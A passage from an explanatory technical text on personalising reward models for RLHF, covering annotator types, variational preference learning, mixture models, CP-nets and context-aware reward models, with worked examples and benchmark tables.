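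Even when the deviations differ, the effect on rankings can be tiny. When Wang and colleagues used their diffusion reward model to pick the best of several responses, with λ at 0.4, accuracy was only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points higher than with the mean alone. On RMB, one of the two benchmarks in that test, leaving out the 30% most uncertain decisions raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 points. So the spread was more useful for deciding which cases to send to a person than for choosing the best response.

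A penalty for spread is harder to justify when the spread comes from disagreement, because it can work against a minority with a strong need. In the student-grant example, mentioning the grant has a mean reward of 1.2, compared with 0 for leaving it out, because the minority who need the information value it at 10. But the 0.01 quantile for mentioning it is −1, the value to everyone else, so the rule that reduced harmful answers in HH-RLHF would leave the grant out.

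The same thing can happen when a developer combines several reward functions by taking the lowest. *RVPO* (2026) has a setting that gradually moves the training objective from the mean of several rewards to their minimum. This suits requirements that a response must meet together, such as accuracy and safety. But if each reward represented a group of students, the minimum would let the richer students' mild annoyance outweigh the poorer students' need.

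Minimizing worst-case regret gives a different answer. Regret is how much worse a choice is than the best one in the same circumstances. Mentioning the grant causes a regret of 1 for richer students, and omitting it causes a regret of 10 for poorer ones, so mentioning it has the smaller worst-case regret. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) uses worst-case regret to guard against errors in an estimated reward, and reports that this is less pessimistic than guarding against the worst-case value. Applying worst-case regret to groups of people requires knowing how much each group gains or loses, which votes alone don't show.

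A chatbot doesn't have to give everyone the same response. Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate language model for each reward model in the set. The system could then show users several answers, combine the answers into one, pick the model that suits a stated preference, or choose a model at random according to its weight.

Random choice preserves variety but doesn't match answers to individual users' preferences. If 60% of users prefer plan A and 40% prefer plan B, a chatbot that recommends the plans in those proportions gives only 52% of users the plan they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always recommending plan A would satisfy 60%. If the chatbot offered both plans and let users choose, everyone could have the one they prefer.

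## Inferring annotator groups that were not recorded

If six of ten annotators prefer the gym programme because they belong to a stable group with its own tastes, a chatbot could serve that group and the other group separately. Datasets rarely record who belongs to which group. But a person's choices on some pairs help predict their choices on others, so a developer can treat the group as a *latent variable*, an unobserved variable that the model has to infer.

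### Working out someone's type

Suppose 60% of people belong to a type that chooses plan A over plan B nine times in ten, and 40% to a type that chooses it once in ten. The pooled rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so an ordinary reward model learns a reward gap of 0.32 between the plans, which matches neither type's preferences.

A new user starts with a 0.60 chance of belonging to the first type. The user judges three pairs like this one and each time picks the option the first type prefers. By Bayes' rule, each choice multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds rise from 1.5 to 13.5, then 121.5, then 1,093.5, and the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.93, then 0.992, then 0.999. If one of the three choices had gone the other way, the probability would be only 0.93.

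The types have to differ on the example choices. If the first type chose A 60% of the time and the second 40%, three matching choices would raise the probability only to 0.84.

In practice the developer has to learn the types as well, by fitting a reward function for each one and making everyone's recorded choices as probable as possible. Several choices from the same person help a great deal here. With the two types above, someone who judges two such pairs picks A both times with probability 0.49. If everyone were alike and chose A 58% of the time, it would be 0.34. One anonymous vote per person can't show that difference. (Exactly when types are identifiable is a separate question.)

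### Variational preference learning

Tastes may not fall into a short list of types. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, VPL, that replaces the list with a vector of numbers, z, describing each person.

1. A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers.
2. A network called the encoder reads these lists for several comparisons by one person, along with the winners. It outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of z, so its answer is a range of people this could be.
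3. Training draws a z from that range and feeds it, together with a new response, to a second network, which outputs the reward r(x, A, z).
4. The Bradley-Terry formula then applies to that kind of person: P(A preferred to B, given z) = σ(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z)).

The exact probability of a choice is an average over every possible z, which is impractical to compute. VPL instead maximises

E[ln P(choice given z)] − κ × KL(q, p)

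where q is the encoder's distribution for the person and p is a fixed or learned distribution for people in general. The first term grows when z helps to predict choices. The second charges the encoder for every claim that this person differs from people in general. When the weight κ is 1, the expression can never exceed the true log-probability, so maximising it pushes up a lower bound.

The KL term can be large. If z has one entry, p is a standard normal distribution, and the encoder outputs a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the KL term is 2.3. In the two-type example, knowing someone's type improves the log-probability of one choice by 0.36 on average, so z would have to help predict about seven choices to offset the KL term. Developers therefore usually set κ far below 1. Poddar and colleagues set it to 0 in their UltraFeedback experiments. That removes the bound and leaves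 nothing in the loss to stop the encoder from being overconfident, so the variances from those models are a poor guide to how much is known about a user.

Rewards for different people can also have very different scales, which hampers reinforcement learning. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues replaced each reward with the average probability that the person would prefer that option to others in the data. This average, the person's own Borda count, improved the robots' success rates. Choosing the questions most informative about z also let the robots reach the same performance with half as many questions.

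The language experiments used simulated users. In the Pets dataset, two types of user agree that birds are the best pets and rabbits the worst, but disagree about cats and dogs. In the UltraFeedback data, each type of user chooses between responses using one of GPT-4's scores, such as helpfulness or honesty.

| Simulated users | Language model | Bradley-Terry accuracy | VPL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
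| Pets, disputed pairs only | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two types | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback, two types | Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| UltraFeedback, four types | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The two-type results look better than they are because Poddar and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the two types disagree, where a single score per response can't average more than 50% accuracy. On these pairs, one error-free choice is also enough to identify a user's type. New users had to answer questions from a fixed list of 100 pairs for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama, so the encoder could learn in advance what each answer meant. The method still worked when a quarter of the example answers were wrong, and it lost no accuracy when all users were alike (77.2% against 77.0%).

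### When the model ignores the person

VPL can also fail without any obvious sign. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that the encoder often produces the same output for everyone, a failure called *posterior collapse* that turns VPL back into a single-score model. With four simulated types from UltraFeedback, this happened at all three values of κ and with both Llama models they tested. At the middle value, VPL's accuracy was 57.0% and 57.1%, compared with 57.1% and 57.4% for plain Bradley-Terry models.

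Kim and Kim attribute the collapse to noisy choices and to a reward network that can predict most of them from the text alone. A large KL penalty is very unlikely to be the main cause, because their largest κ was 0.00003. With two types, VPL collapsed at the smallest κ but not at the middle one. Even without the collapse, it beat Bradley-Terry by only about 0.1 percentage points, so a z that varies between people is not necessarily useful. Bradley-Terry scored 62% on two types here, not 50%, so the types evidently agree on many of these test pairs. *CoPL* (2025) reports a similar failure in four simulated groups, where the user vectors learned by earlier methods did not cluster by group.

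Kim and Kim's remedy is to invent for each annotator an opposite who makes every choice the other way round, and to train the encoder to give the two mirror-image means. They saw no collapse in any of their tests. Accuracy rose to 61.6% and 62.2% with four types, and by about one point with two types.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) focuses on the model's uncertainty about each user. It derives a normal distribution from each example comparison and multiplies these distributions. The product is always narrower than each individual distribution, even when their means are far apart, so the method relies on the encoder to give confusing examples a wide distribution.

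### A mixture weighted by prompt

Most public datasets don't say which choices came from the same person. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, try to find types anyway. They train K small reward functions on top of one frozen reward model, plus a router that reads the prompt and gives each function a weight:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ wₖ(x) × σ(rₖ(x, A) − rₖ(x, B)), summed over k

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the recorded winner, plus a term that pulls the weights towards equality so that no single function gets most of the weight. A second stage adjusts the router with about 50 examples per criterion, whose prompts state what the user cares about. For each example, the method multiplies each function's weight by the probability that function gave to the recorded choice, raised to the power 1/τ, and trains the router to predict the result.

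With τ = 1, this is the Bayes' rule calculation above. Shen and colleagues used 0.001 or less. At 0.001, if one function gave the choice a probability of 0.51 and another gave it 0.50, the first function's weight relative to the second is multiplied by about 400 million. Each example therefore puts almost all the weight on one function, and only averaging across examples protects the router from a bad label.

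They tested MiCRo on HelpSteer2, which has five criteria, and on RPR, which has nine, such as clarity, humour and scientific rigour. The table gives average accuracy across the criteria.

| | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| MiCRo after both stages | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| MiCRo, best function for each criterion | 81.1% | 92.1% |

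The last row is an upper limit because the function was chosen using the test labels. The gain on RPR also shrank with more ordinary training data. After training on a mixed collection of about 700,000 pairs, MiCRo scored 81.1% on RPR, compared with 80.0% for a single-score model.

These "types" are rating criteria that the researchers pooled and then tested whether MiCRo could separate, so the experiment doesn't show that MiCRo finds groups of people. On RPR, most of the ten functions fell into two groups. One function was right on 100% of clarity pairs and 28% of linguistic creativity pairs, while another was right on 9% and 90%, respectively.

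Shen and colleagues also prove that a single Bradley-Terry model has an error it can't remove when types differ. If every type makes up at least a share ρ of the population, the average loss is at least

2ρK × (variance of the types' choice probabilities) + H

where H is the loss of a model that knows which type produced each label. In the two-type example, ρ is 0.4, K is 2 and the variance of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.16, so the first term is 0.26. H is 0.33. The bound is therefore 0.58, and the best single model's actual loss is 0.68.

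The published theorem first averages each type's probability over pairs drawn independently from one language model. Either order of a pair is equally likely, so that average is one half for every type, and the variance term vanishes. The argument does hold when applied to one pair at a time, as it is here. More importantly in practice, the error is irreducible only in comparison with a model that is given the annotator's type. A mixture that receives only the prompt also lacks this information, so its best prediction for this pair is 0.58, and its loss is also 0.68.

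### Neural processes and Pareto-optimal sets

*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural process, a network that learns how to learn from small sets of examples. The network encodes each of a user's example choices, averages the encodings and feeds the average to the reward model, so it can handle any number of examples. On an artificial problem with two types of user, accuracy rose from 75% with no examples to 80% with one, 88% with three and 97% with ten. On UltraFeedback pairs where helpfulness and honesty conflict, the method with ten examples performed nearly as well as separate models trained for each type of user.

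They also calculated how much this depends on how often the types conflict. With two equally common types and error-free answers, the chance of misidentifying someone's type from one example is half the share of pairs on which the types agree. If they agree on three-quarters of pairs, the error is 37.5% after one example, and the same calculation gives 21% after three and 3% after ten. A model trained on pairs where the types conflicted only half the time was also significantly worse at telling them apart than models trained on more conflict.

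*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) treats every recorded comparison as a separate objective. The method starts with a pool of random reward models and puts the comparisons in random order. It keeps the models that get the first comparison right, then those that also get the second right, and so on, ignoring any comparison that none of the remaining models gets right. One of the models left at the end joins the next pool. The selection repeats with new random orders, which favour different models, and small random changes to the models supply new candidates. The developer can then use a few of a user's choices to pick a model from the final pool.

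If annotators make no mistakes, the best policy for each group is on the Pareto front of these objectives, though a policy on the front may not suit any actual group. Mistakes are also a problem for this method, because a careless click that comes first in the order eliminates every model inconsistent with it.

On the jailbreak test described earlier, the rate of preferring harmful answers was 25.1% with a single score. Averaging the pool's scores lowered it to 17.6%, and using their 10th percentile lowered it to 15.0%. The categorical model's low quantile did slightly better, at 13.4%.

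### Results from real people

PRISM is the main test of these methods on real people, because it records which participant made each judgement. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, talked with several chatbots, often about values and controversial subjects, and scored the responses. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark built from the judgements of about 720 of these participants and 131 Chatbot Arena users. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues kept prompts that seemed open to personal taste and response pairs on which five AI judges disagreed. This selection should favour personalisation.

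The benchmark includes VPL and two related methods, PAL and GPO. PAL represents each user as a blend of a few prototypes, and GPO predicts a group's preferences from examples. The ranges cover Llama models of different sizes.

| Method | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | 58.2–58.3% | 54.9–56.7% |
| PAL | 54.2–56.8% | 56.7–60.6% |
| GPO | 55.3–56.5% | 53.9–58.1% |
| Bradley-Terry, same score for everyone | 61.7–64.3% | 68.3–71.5% |

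The unpersonalised model performed best in every comparison. It had the advantage of training on the full datasets, while the others could use only data from users with enough example choices. But a developer would face the same trade-off between personalisation and the amount of training data. *PEBS* (2026) reports a similar figure for a pooled model on PRISM, 64.0% on participants who were not in its training data.

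It is hard to say how much better a method could do. If PRISM's participants were only as consistent as the people who repeated 68% of their choices after three days, a perfect model of each person could predict at most about 80% of their choices. Some of the missing 16 points could come from stable differences between people, which a better method might learn.

Scarce data is one obstacle. The median PRISM user in Ryan and colleagues' benchmark supplied 22 pairs, many from the same conversation, and the median Chatbot Arena user supplied seven. *LoRe* (2025), which prepared PRISM differently, had fewer than four examples per person. It found that VPL and PAL performed well on a dataset of Reddit summaries with 40 users but poorly on datasets with many users. Giving VPL and PAL more examples of a new user's choices barely changed their accuracy, so scarcity isn't the whole explanation.

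Recording demographics may not be a good substitute for inferring annotator types. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge correctly predicted 53.9% of PRISM users' choices when Ryan and colleagues gave it each user's demographic details, and 57.8% when it saw some of the user's past choices. Adding written descriptions of users to the Bradley-Terry model made no clear difference.

Some results reported on PRISM use synthetic preferences instead of real people's choices. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) kept PRISM's participants and prompts but had language models generate 50 preferences for each prompt.

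### Too few types, and small ones

A developer has to guess the number of types. In Shen and colleagues' tests, using too few reward functions lowered accuracy, while extra ones did little harm because the router gave them low weights. However, the second stage needed more labelled examples when there were more functions.

When there are too few reward functions for every group, small groups are the first to be left without one. In the 60–40 example, telling the two types apart improves the log-probability of each choice by 0.36 on average. If the second type made up only 2% of people, the improvement would be 0.03, about a tenth as large. Using a spare function for a distinction within the majority might then improve the fit more. None of the results reported from the experiments on real people show whether small groups keep their own reward function.

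### Whose type to serve

Suppose the developer has found two types correctly, and knows how much each one values the exercise plans.

| | Value to 90% of users | Value to 10% of users | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym programme for everyone | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Home sessions for everyone | 6 | 4 | 5.8 | 4 |
| Each type's preferred plan | 10 | 4 | 9.4 | 4 |

Serving each type separately is best on both measures, but some decisions, such as a default style or a safety rule, have to be the same for everyone. Ryan and colleagues and Poddar and colleagues also warn that personalisation can encourage flattery. Poddar and colleagues suggest that designers list topics on which a chatbot should not adapt to the user.

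If everyone gets the same response, averaging picks the gym programme. *Max-min aggregation* picks the response whose value to the worst-off group is highest, which here is the home sessions. Each member of the majority then loses 4 points so that each member of a group one-ninth its size can gain 4. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, applies this rule to groups it infers with a mixture of reward models.

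Max-min also depends heavily on how well the developer has identified the types. Extra reward functions do little harm to predictions because their weights are low, but max-min ignores weights, so a function that matches no real person could become the "worst-off group" and decide the outcome. Using the 10th percentile of a pool of models reduces this risk, but it would also ignore a real group that makes up only 5% of the pool. Max-min also needs a common scale for different people's values, which can't be derived from comparisons. Each person's Borda count would provide one, but only by convention.

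*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training losses as implicit voting rules. A personalised chatbot still needs such a rule for new users. In the table's example, averaging gives a newcomer the gym programme, which suits nine out of ten users. If a newcomer from the minority then makes a choice that minority users are nine times as likely to make as majority users, the probability that they belong to the minority rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and both plans have an expected value of 5. They have to make a second such choice before averaging favours the home sessions, whereas someone from the majority gets the right plan from the start.

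## Preferences that depend on a stated context

A developer doesn't have to infer what kind of user is asking if someone can state the circumstance that matters. The gym programme is the better exercise plan for a user with a healthy knee, but the home sessions are better for one recovering from knee surgery. This is a *conditional preference*, which holds only in some circumstances and may reverse in others.

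### Conditional preference networks

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes a format for writing down preferences that depend on context, the *conditional preference network* or CP-net. It treats every option as a list of *variables*, such as the soup and the wine in a meal. For each variable, the person names its *parents*, the other variables that can change which value they prefer. They then rank the variable's values for every combination of parent values, and these rankings form its *preference table*.

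Each line in a preference table holds "all else equal", so it compares only options that match on every other variable. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant this only for tables of much the same height, wood and price.

In their main example, a diner chooses a soup and a wine.

| Variable | Parent | Preference |
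|---|---|---|
| Soup | none | fish over vegetable |
| Wine | soup | with fish soup, white over red; with vegetable soup, red over white |

These three preferences are enough to rank all four meals:

1. Fish soup with white wine beats fish soup with red, by the wine table.
2. Fish soup with red wine beats vegetable soup with red, by the soup table, since the wine is the same.
3. Vegetable soup with red wine beats vegetable soup with white, by the wine table.

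Step 2 ranks fish soup with the wrong wine above vegetable soup with the right one, which the diner may not have intended. More generally, a parent's preference always outranks its child's. Someone who cares mainly about matching the wine to the soup would rather have vegetable soup if the wine is red. For that person, the soup preference also depends on the wine, so the network contains a loop. Boutilier and colleagues prove that a network without loops is always consistent, but one with loops can be inconsistent.

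Ties can cause contradictions too. Suppose the diner reports being indifferent between the soups, all else equal, and keeps the same wine preferences. Fish with white then beats fish with red, which ties with vegetable with red, which beats vegetable with white. But vegetable with white ties with fish with white, so fish with white would have to be better than itself.

Separate scores for soup and wine can't represent the diner's preferences, even without ties. Suppose a meal's score is s(soup) + w(wine). Preferring white with fish soup requires w(white) > w(red), because s(fish) is on both sides and cancels. Preferring red with vegetable soup requires the opposite, so no scores can satisfy both preferences, however many meals the diner compares.

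Scoring whole meals solves this, for example with 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the order above. An ordinary reward model scores the whole response, so it can learn the rule if both the soup and the wine appear in the text. If someone asks for a wine recommendation without mentioning the soup, the model must give white wine the same score for all diners, which is the problem of hidden context again.

### What the tables leave unranked

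Suppose the diner also prefers cake to fruit for dessert, whatever the soup. Leaving the wine aside, fish soup with cake is the best combination and vegetable soup with fruit is the worst. But the tables don't rank fish soup with fruit against vegetable soup with cake, because the diner never said whether soup matters more than dessert.

With more independent variables, most pairs are unranked. For example, if there are ten variables with two values each, one option beats another only when it is at least as good on all ten, which is true of 11% of pairs.

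Dependence between variables leaves fewer pairs unranked. In another of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, the diner prefers meat to fish as a main course, and wants fish soup only if the main course is meat. With the same wine preferences as before, the tables rank all but one of the 28 pairs of meals. The unranked pair is fish with vegetable soup and red wine, which violates only the main-course preference, and meat with vegetable soup and white wine, which violates the two lower preferences, for soup and wine.

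Such a pair isn't necessarily incomparable under the small-improvement test. The diner may have a firm preference that the tables don't contain, and one more question would reveal it.

### The cost of comparing options

Finding the best option in a CP-net without loops is easy. A program starts with the variables that have no parents, gives each its preferred value, and works down through the network.

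Comparing two options is harder. To show that one beats the other, the program must find a chain of single improvements leading from the worse to the better, like the three steps between the meals. If each variable has two values and at most one parent, the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. If variables can have several parents but at most one directed path connects any two variables, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* that for networks of any shape, including those with loops, comparison is PSPACE-complete, a class that most computer scientists believe is harder still. Checking such a network for contradictions is equally hard.

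The tables can also become very large. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (Yaman and desJardins, 2012) describes an online auctioneer who accepts cheques for cheap items and wants a credit card for expensive ones. If the price can take 1,000 values, the payment table needs 1,000 rows. The paper splits the price at $50, which leaves two rows. That works when a preference changes at a single threshold, but the number of rows also multiplies with each parent, and ten yes-or-no parents require 1,024 rows.

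For a chatbot, the main obstacle is that free text has no fixed list of variables. An exercise plan has a length, a tone, a level of difficulty and many other features, and the user's preference about each might depend on any fact about them. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, note that identifying the relevant features can be difficult in real problems, and they use a language model to propose them. A CP-net also doesn't represent probabilities, so it can't record a 6–4 vote.

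A language model can also work from a plain-language description. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), students describe the courses they want, and a language model answers comparison questions for them. The model often made mistakes when the description was long and mentioned many courses, but prompting it to reason in structured steps reduced these errors.

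### Reward models that read the context

A reward model can take a text description of the circumstances as an extra input. The gym programme can then score higher than the home sessions when the description is "healthy" and lower when it is "recovering from knee surgery". The formula is the same as in variational preference learning, except that written text replaces the inferred numbers z, so a person can read the context and correct it.

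The context can also consist of examples. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) gives the reward model several comparisons that share a criterion, such as brevity. The model then outputs a Beta distribution over the probability that A is preferred. This distribution can be wide when the examples leave the answer uncertain.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that context often changes how much a feature matters, while the underlying preference stays the same. When a stove becomes hot, a robot should keep further away from it, but the robot's owner values safety over efficiency as much as before. Surgery makes strain on the knee more important without changing the user's wish to stay healthy. With simulated users, learning the stable preference separately from the importance of each feature took a tenth as many comparisons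 as existing methods. But the approach needs a list of features, which is easier to write for a robot near a stove than for a chatbot.

### Choosing a context, then judging

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) divide preference modeling into two steps. The system first chooses a context for an ambiguous prompt, then judges the responses given that context. The paper shows how each step contributes to the error in the reward gap.

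Let Δ(z) be the true gap between two responses in context z, and D(z) the gap that the reward model predicts. Let p(z) be the true probability of the context given the prompt, and q(z) the probability that the system assigns to it. The overall gap is the average over contexts, and its error is at most:

Σ p(z) × |Δ(z) − D(z)| + Σ |D(z)| × |p(z) − q(z)|

The first sum is the error in judging responses once the context is known. The second is the error in guessing the context, and a wrong guess matters more where the reward model predicts a large gap.

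Suppose the gym programme is better than the home sessions by 1 for users with healthy knees and worse by 4 for the 25% who are recovering from surgery. The average gap is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25, so the home sessions are slightly better overall. A system that judges both cases perfectly but assumes that everyone is healthy predicts a gap of 1, so this assumption alone makes it rank the gym programme first. The first sum is then zero and the second is 1 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.25, which equals the error in the predicted gap.

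If the prompt comes from one user with a definite context c, and the system guesses the context g, the bound is simpler:

|Δ(c) − D(c)| + |D(c) − D(g)|

For a user recovering from surgery, the true gap is −4. Suppose the reward model would predict −3 with the surgery included in its input, but the system guesses that the user is healthy and predicts 1. The total error is 5, of which 1 comes from the model's judgement given the correct context and 4 from the wrong guess about the context.

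A more detailed context makes it easier to judge which response is better, but the right context becomes harder to guess. With no context, all of the error comes from the judgement. If the context is "the better response is A", judging is trivial, but finding the right context means answering the original question. Pitis and colleagues expect useful contexts to lie between these extremes.

Their standard for a correct answer is the average value over contexts, but a developer could use the majority vote instead. If the users in the example voted according to the Bradley-Terry formula, about 55% would pick the gym programme, and an ordinary reward model would rank it first. Keeping the contexts separate lets the developer choose either standard.

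### Training on preferences that reverse

A reward model could do well on many datasets without using the context, because the same response is usually better in every context. Pitis and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in pairs, so that every context has a counterpart that reverses the preference. In one pair, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better response discusses vitamins and the history of the dish if the essay is for a nutrition class, but sales if it is for a business competition.

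The context is either a criterion (a short statement of what matters) or a scenario that explains why someone is asking. People who judged 100 examples of each kind agreed with the labels on 97% of the criterion examples and 95% of the scenario examples. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model on the reversing pairs and some ordinary preference data. The last column in the table uses another team's dataset, in which the context is a system prompt (standing instructions to a chatbot).

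| Model | Criteria, context hidden | Criteria, context shown | Scenarios, context shown | System prompts, context shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Same model after training on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, as a judge | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The last column is the best evidence that training on reversals helps in general. In the other columns, the test examples came from the same process as the training examples, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote them to be easy to judge once the context was known.

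Pitis and colleagues also tested whether models follow a context that conflicts with their usual preferences. They took 1,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena and added an instruction to reward bad responses. A model that followed the instruction should match the human choices much less than half the time. The original Mistral model matched 64.8% of them, the retrained one 51.8% and GPT-4 Turbo 39.3%. Training on reversals weakened the Mistral model's usual preferences on these pairs but did not reverse them.

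### Long profiles and tailored prompts

The contexts in these examples contained only relevant information. A real user profile might mention the knee surgery among unrelated details, such as the user's taste in films and views on taxes. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models can find the relevant part.

The test uses 288 profiles that combine answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, with preferences about style. A full profile has around 200 statements about values and four about style, such as a liking for short or warm responses. GPT-4o wrote pairs of responses to 24 prompts, and crossing these with the profiles gave 165,888 comparisons. The six models tested were two trained reward models and four language models acting as judges.

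Accuracy was 42% without any context, and the best model reached about 75% with the full profile. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, but this was by design, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under that condition. The result still shows that a model can work out the answers from the relevant statements. The best model's errors on the other 25% or so must then come largely from failing to pick out and weigh those statements, much like the errors with long course descriptions. All six models were small or low-cost, so stronger ones might do better.

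When one response matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, and the models weren't told which to prioritise, they favoured style by an average of 33 percentage points. They still did so when the profile contained four statements of each kind, so the length of the values section wasn't the cause. The benchmark counts the response that matches the user's values as correct, but neither response is clearly correct because the profile doesn't specify which preference matters more. Developers should ask users for that ranking or set it themselves and disclose it.

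*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) includes the context in the prompt. Each of the 1,097 test items has four responses in different styles and four prompts, each written to make a different response the best one. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers.

A reward model that ignored the differences between prompts would rank the four responses the same way every time, getting exactly 50% of the pairs right and picking the best response 25% of the time. The table compares two of the strongest models with that baseline. The last column shows how often a model ranked all four responses in the same order across three phrasings of a prompt.

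| Model | Pairs | Best of four | Same order across phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring differences between prompts | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, asked to rank all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |

Both models used the context, but they often missed what the prompt asked for. Rewording the prompt usually changed the large Qwen model's ranking, and the model was no more accurate than a trained reward model with about a thirtieth as many parameters. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model even beat the 20-billion-parameter version on all three reported measures.

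Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses in *RMGAP*. Its main results include no human score, so some of the errors may be on items where people would disagree too. The responses differ only in style, so the test doesn't show whether a reward model that handles style requests well would also account for a constraint such as a healing knee that rules out barbells.

### Reversing a user's history

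Many personalised reward models receive the user's past comparisons as context, with the chosen and rejected responses labelled. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models use the labels. The researchers swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the history but left the text of the responses unchanged, so that the history described a user with the opposite tastes. Only 14% of the predictions that were correct before the swap changed.

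The models did make some use of the history. With two simulated types of user, adding it raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on its training data from 49.6% to 99.8%, but its accuracy on new comparisons was only 51.9%, barely better than chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before. Such shortcuts would help a model memorise the training answers but not predict new ones.

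The test therefore detected models that had hardly learned to personalise. The result is good evidence against training small models this way, but weaker evidence about large models that already follow written instructions.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) offers another possible explanation. Its theory predicts that binary choices alone don't carry enough information for a model to use examples in its input to adapt to preferences it hasn't seen in training. Its experiments on synthetic data matched this prediction.

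### Test-time training

Wang and colleagues' remedy is *test-time training*, which changes some of the model's weights for each user when it is in use. For every past comparison, the method takes the model's internal activations at the end of the chosen response, k⁺, and at the end of the rejected one, k⁻. It then updates a weight matrix W inside the network:

new W = W + η × v × (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here η sets the size of the update, and v is a vector computed from the layer that produces the reward, so it points roughly toward a higher score. After the update, a new response scores higher if its activations resemble k⁺ and lower if they resemble k⁻. The update is a single calculation rather than the usual repeated training steps. The history also no longer has to be in the prompt, which made scoring 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast.

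Swapping the labels turns k⁺ − k⁻ into k⁻ − k⁺, so the adjustment to the reward gap keeps its size and changes sign. The proof covers a network with one such layer. The final prediction can stay the same, because the adjustment is added to a gap that all users share. If the shared gap is 0.3 and the history adds 0.5, the total is 0.8, and swapping the labels gives −0.2, which reverses the prediction. If the shared gap is 0.7, the totals are 1.2 and 0.2, so the prediction stays the same. In the experiments, 78% of correct predictions changed after the swap.

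The table shows the Llama model's accuracy on new comparisons. The first two columns use simulated types from UltraFeedback. In the last column, each user chooses according to a different mixture of existing reward models.

| Method | Two types | Four types | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for everyone | 49.9% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| History in the prompt | 51.9% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.2% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
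| A few weights fitted to each user | 70.7% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
| Test-time training | 74.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% |

Test-time training did best on all three, and the results were similar with a smaller Qwen model. The gain was large with two types and modest elsewhere. Variational preference learning did much better with two types in its original tests, so these comparisons depend heavily on the set-up. All the users were simulated, so test-time training may do worse with real people.

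### When the user hasn't stated the context

Most prompts don't contain the context, so someone still has to supply it. Pitis and colleagues compared several sources of context, using the Mistral model they had trained on reversals.

| Dataset | Source of the context | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) | Researchers, one for each category | 88.7% | 91.9% |
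| RewardBench | Researchers, one for each category | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4, from the prompt and responses | 77.2% | 78.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4, after seeing which response the user chose | 77.2% | 90.9% |

A guessed context barely helped. Knowing the true context would probably help more, but by less than the 90.9% suggests, because GPT-4 had seen the answer and could describe a context to fit it. The researchers' contexts added about three points, which is encouraging for developers who know what their application is for. For example, a physiotherapy company can state in the system prompt that its users are recovering from injuries.

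For a general chatbot, Pitis and colleagues suggest paying annotators to write down the context they have in mind and training a model to predict that context. This would turn some hidden context into an input. It wouldn't help with facts the annotators never had, such as the knee surgery.

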